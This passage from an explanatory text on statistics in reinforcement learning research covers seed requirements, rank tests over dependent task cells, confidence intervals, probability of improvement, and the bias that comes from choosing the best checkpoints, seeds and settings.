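Ranking many algorithms takes more runs than comparing two. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) studied eight standard reinforcement learning algorithms on 14 classic tasks, none involving preferences. They ran every algorithm about 334,000 times on every task, so they knew nearly exactly how the scores vary. From these results they then drew 1,000 simulated experiments of each size, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm and task, and calculated bootstrap intervals for the average normalised scores.

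With 100 seeds and equal weight on every task, the intervals were still about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. Similar algorithms were the hardest to tell apart, as the power formula implies. Adding tasks tended to reduce the uncertainty. The intervals were also unreliable in small experiments. For equal weights, the main text recommends at least 100 seeds, but a figure caption gives a minimum of 50.

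These numbers are somewhat pessimistic because Jordan and colleagues count two algorithms as different only if their intervals don't overlap, and they widen each interval to allow for all 112 combinations of algorithm and task. If errors are equal and independent, this method needs about 2.5 times as many seeds as testing all 28 pairs of algorithms directly and correcting for multiple comparisons. Even so, reducing a thousand seeds by that factor leaves about 400, far more than most researchers can run.

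Human labels add to the cost. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two preference-based methods takes 17 runs of each method on each game, or 238 runs over the seven Atari games in the 2017 experiments. At an estimated $61 per run, those runs would have cost about $14,500.

Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should soften their claims about rankings and spend more effort on experiments that test how an algorithm works. They found such experiments in only 35% of the empirical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, while 91% compared performance. The GAPO paper includes a good example of an experiment that tests how an algorithm works. When GAPO was trained with 20% of the labels flipped, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. Each fifth contained about 400 pairs, so the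 gap is 4.5 times its standard error, far too large to come from the choice of pairs. This supports the proposed explanation of why GAPO tolerates label errors, and it takes much less work than ranking GAPO against every competitor. The result doesn't establish that another training run would show the same gap.

### Twenty-four cells from six tasks

Researchers sometimes combine results from several tasks in one test. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* compares its method, SARA, with three others on six tasks, at label error rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The others are Preference Transformer (PT), a version of PT that drops the labels it fits worst (PT+ADT), and DPPO, which learns a policy without a separate reward function. There are 24 combinations of task and error rate, or cells, and each method's score in a cell is an average over eight seeds.

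The comparison uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows:

1. Subtract the competitor's score from SARA's score in each cell.
2. Rank the 24 differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and, separately, the ranks of the negative ones.
4. Compare the smaller sum with the values expected if every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

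All three comparisons had p-values below 0.01. Against PT, for example, SARA scored higher in 16 cells and lower in eight. The smaller rank sum was 57, when about 150 would be typical for equal methods, and the p-value was 0.0065.

The test assumes that the 24 differences are independent, but the four cells for each task share the same recorded behaviour, segment pairs, original human labels and seeds. On one walking task, SARA's lead over PT was 3.8, 3.6, 4.6 and 6.8 points at the four error rates. These look more like four measurements of one advantage than four separate pieces of evidence.

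For a claim about performance across tasks, the unit should be the task. Averaging over the error rates leaves six differences per comparison:

| SARA compared with | Mean difference | p-value, 24 cells | p-value, 6 tasks | 95% t-interval, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT | 5.5 | 0.0065 | 0.06 | 0 to 11 |
| PT+ADT | 4.9 | 0.0016 | 0.03 | 1 to 9 |
| DPPO | 14.9 | 0.0011 | 0.06 | 1 to 29 |

With six tasks, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/64, or about 0.03, so no result could have reached 0.01. SARA had the higher average on five of the six tasks against PT and DPPO and on all six against PT+ADT, so the evidence still favours it, but much less strongly than the published p-values suggest. The evidence may be weaker still because the tasks come in pairs that use the same simulated robot or kitchen, so there may be fewer than six independent comparisons.

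The test also leaves out two tasks with a simulated hand, which the main results exclude because the scores were highly variable and similar across methods. Leaving out tasks on which the methods look alike makes the remaining differences look more consistent.

Pooling the error rates hides how much larger SARA's lead over PT was at the higher rates. Its average lead was about 1 point with no added errors or with 10%, but 11 points with 20% and 9 points with 40%. The paper claims that SARA is robust to label errors, so a more relevant analysis would calculate how much each method's score falls on each task as errors increase, and compare the two methods across the six tasks.

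### Tests and intervals

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests. They object to dividing results into significant and non-significant, and note that readers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no difference, or a significant one for evidence that the difference matters. Even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs. They recommend instead reporting the size of the improvement with an interval.

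Colas and colleagues instead call significance checks mandatory. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also favours them, because they give researchers a statistical argument rather than a comparison of averages from a few trials. It suggests a simple two-sample t-test to judge whether a gain is due to the algorithm or to noise, and warns against over-interpreting the result. A test also lets researchers set the false positive rate in advance, which they can't do when judging a plot by eye.

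A 95% interval for the difference between two methods excludes zero exactly when the matching test gives a p-value below 0.05, so reporting the interval in effect reports the test as well. The interval is more useful because it also shows which differences remain plausible. RUNE's five-point lead over PEBBLE, for example, is not significant, and the interval of −124 to 134 shows that the experiment was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction. To claim that two methods perform about equally well, a researcher should choose a margin in advance, such as 30 points either side of zero, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

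Agarwal and colleagues also propose reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of the new method beats a run of the old one on a randomly chosen task. To estimate it for one task, the researcher compares every run of one method with every run of the other and counts the wins. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, several published improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. For normally distributed scores, a difference of one standard deviation corresponds to 76%. The measure does not account for the size of each win, so it is best reported with the difference in means, and it needs its own interval. GAPO wins all nine comparisons between its runs and SimPO's, but three runs of each method are too few to conclude that the probability is 100%.

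### Choosing seeds, checkpoints and settings

All these calculations assume that the researcher didn't use the scores to decide which ones to report. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints (saved versions of its policy) that are equally good, and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations of that noise above the true value.

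| Number of equally good candidates | Average excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard deviations |
| 5 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 20 | 1.9 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations |

If the noise has a standard deviation of 80 points, reporting each run's best checkpoint adds about 123 points to the score. Averaging five runs and then choosing the best point on the average curve adds about 55. Scores from neighbouring checkpoints are usually correlated, which makes both figures smaller.

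Using the same rule to choose checkpoints for both methods doesn't make the comparison fair if one method is noisier. If one method's scores have a standard deviation of 80 points and the other's 40, choosing the best of ten checkpoints gives the noisier method an advantage of about 62 points from noise alone. This could favour agents with learned rewards, whose performance sometimes drops and recovers during training. As with CURL, Agarwal and colleagues found that scoring by the maximum could explain much of the apparent improvement of another Atari algorithm, SUNRISE, over DER. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of evaluation episodes and reporting its score on another avoids this bias, as does reporting the final policy.

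Selecting the best seeds has the same effect, and Henderson and colleagues criticise papers that report only the best few of a larger number of trials. Averaging only the best five of ten runs raises the mean by about 0.74 standard deviations, or 67 points for the invented method, and makes the runs look more consistent than they are.

Tuning one method more than the other biases the comparison. If the researcher in the earlier tuning example compared the best of the ten settings with five runs of an equally good baseline that has only one setting, the tuned method would appear significantly better about 14% of the time, instead of the expected 2.5%.

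The GAPO experiment avoids part of this problem by leaving the development seed out of the comparison. GAPO's length-controlled win rate was 35.70% with that seed, higher than with any of the three new ones. Selection would produce this result, but it would also happen by chance one time in four. New seeds don't remove all of the bias, because GAPO's settings were the ones that scored best on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and a setting that happens to suit the 805 prompts keeps its advantage when the seeds change. In the trials of different settings, GAPO's ordinary win rate ranged from 35.7% to 38.7% depending on how many pairs shared a parameter shift.

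Adding runs until a result becomes significant is another form of selection. A researcher who tests two equal methods after 5, 10, 15 and 20 runs, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will get a false positive about 13% of the time.

A large table of results also gives many chances to find a striking difference. The SARA paper notes that competing methods lost up to 73% of their performance between no added label errors and a 20% error rate. That figure is the largest of 18 possible drops. It comes from one hopping task, where DPPO's score fell from 108 to 29. At a 40% error rate its score was 55, so the drop at 20% may be partly due to luck or to the particular labels that were flipped.

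If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons corrects for this, as it does for the evaluations along a learning curve. The difference between PEBBLE and SURF on Walker has a p-value of about 0.02, but it was one of 18 possible comparisons between three methods on six tasks. The corrected threshold is therefore 0.05/18, or about 0.003, and the p-value is above it. If the experimenters had named that comparison as their main question before training any agents, 0.05 would have been the right threshold.
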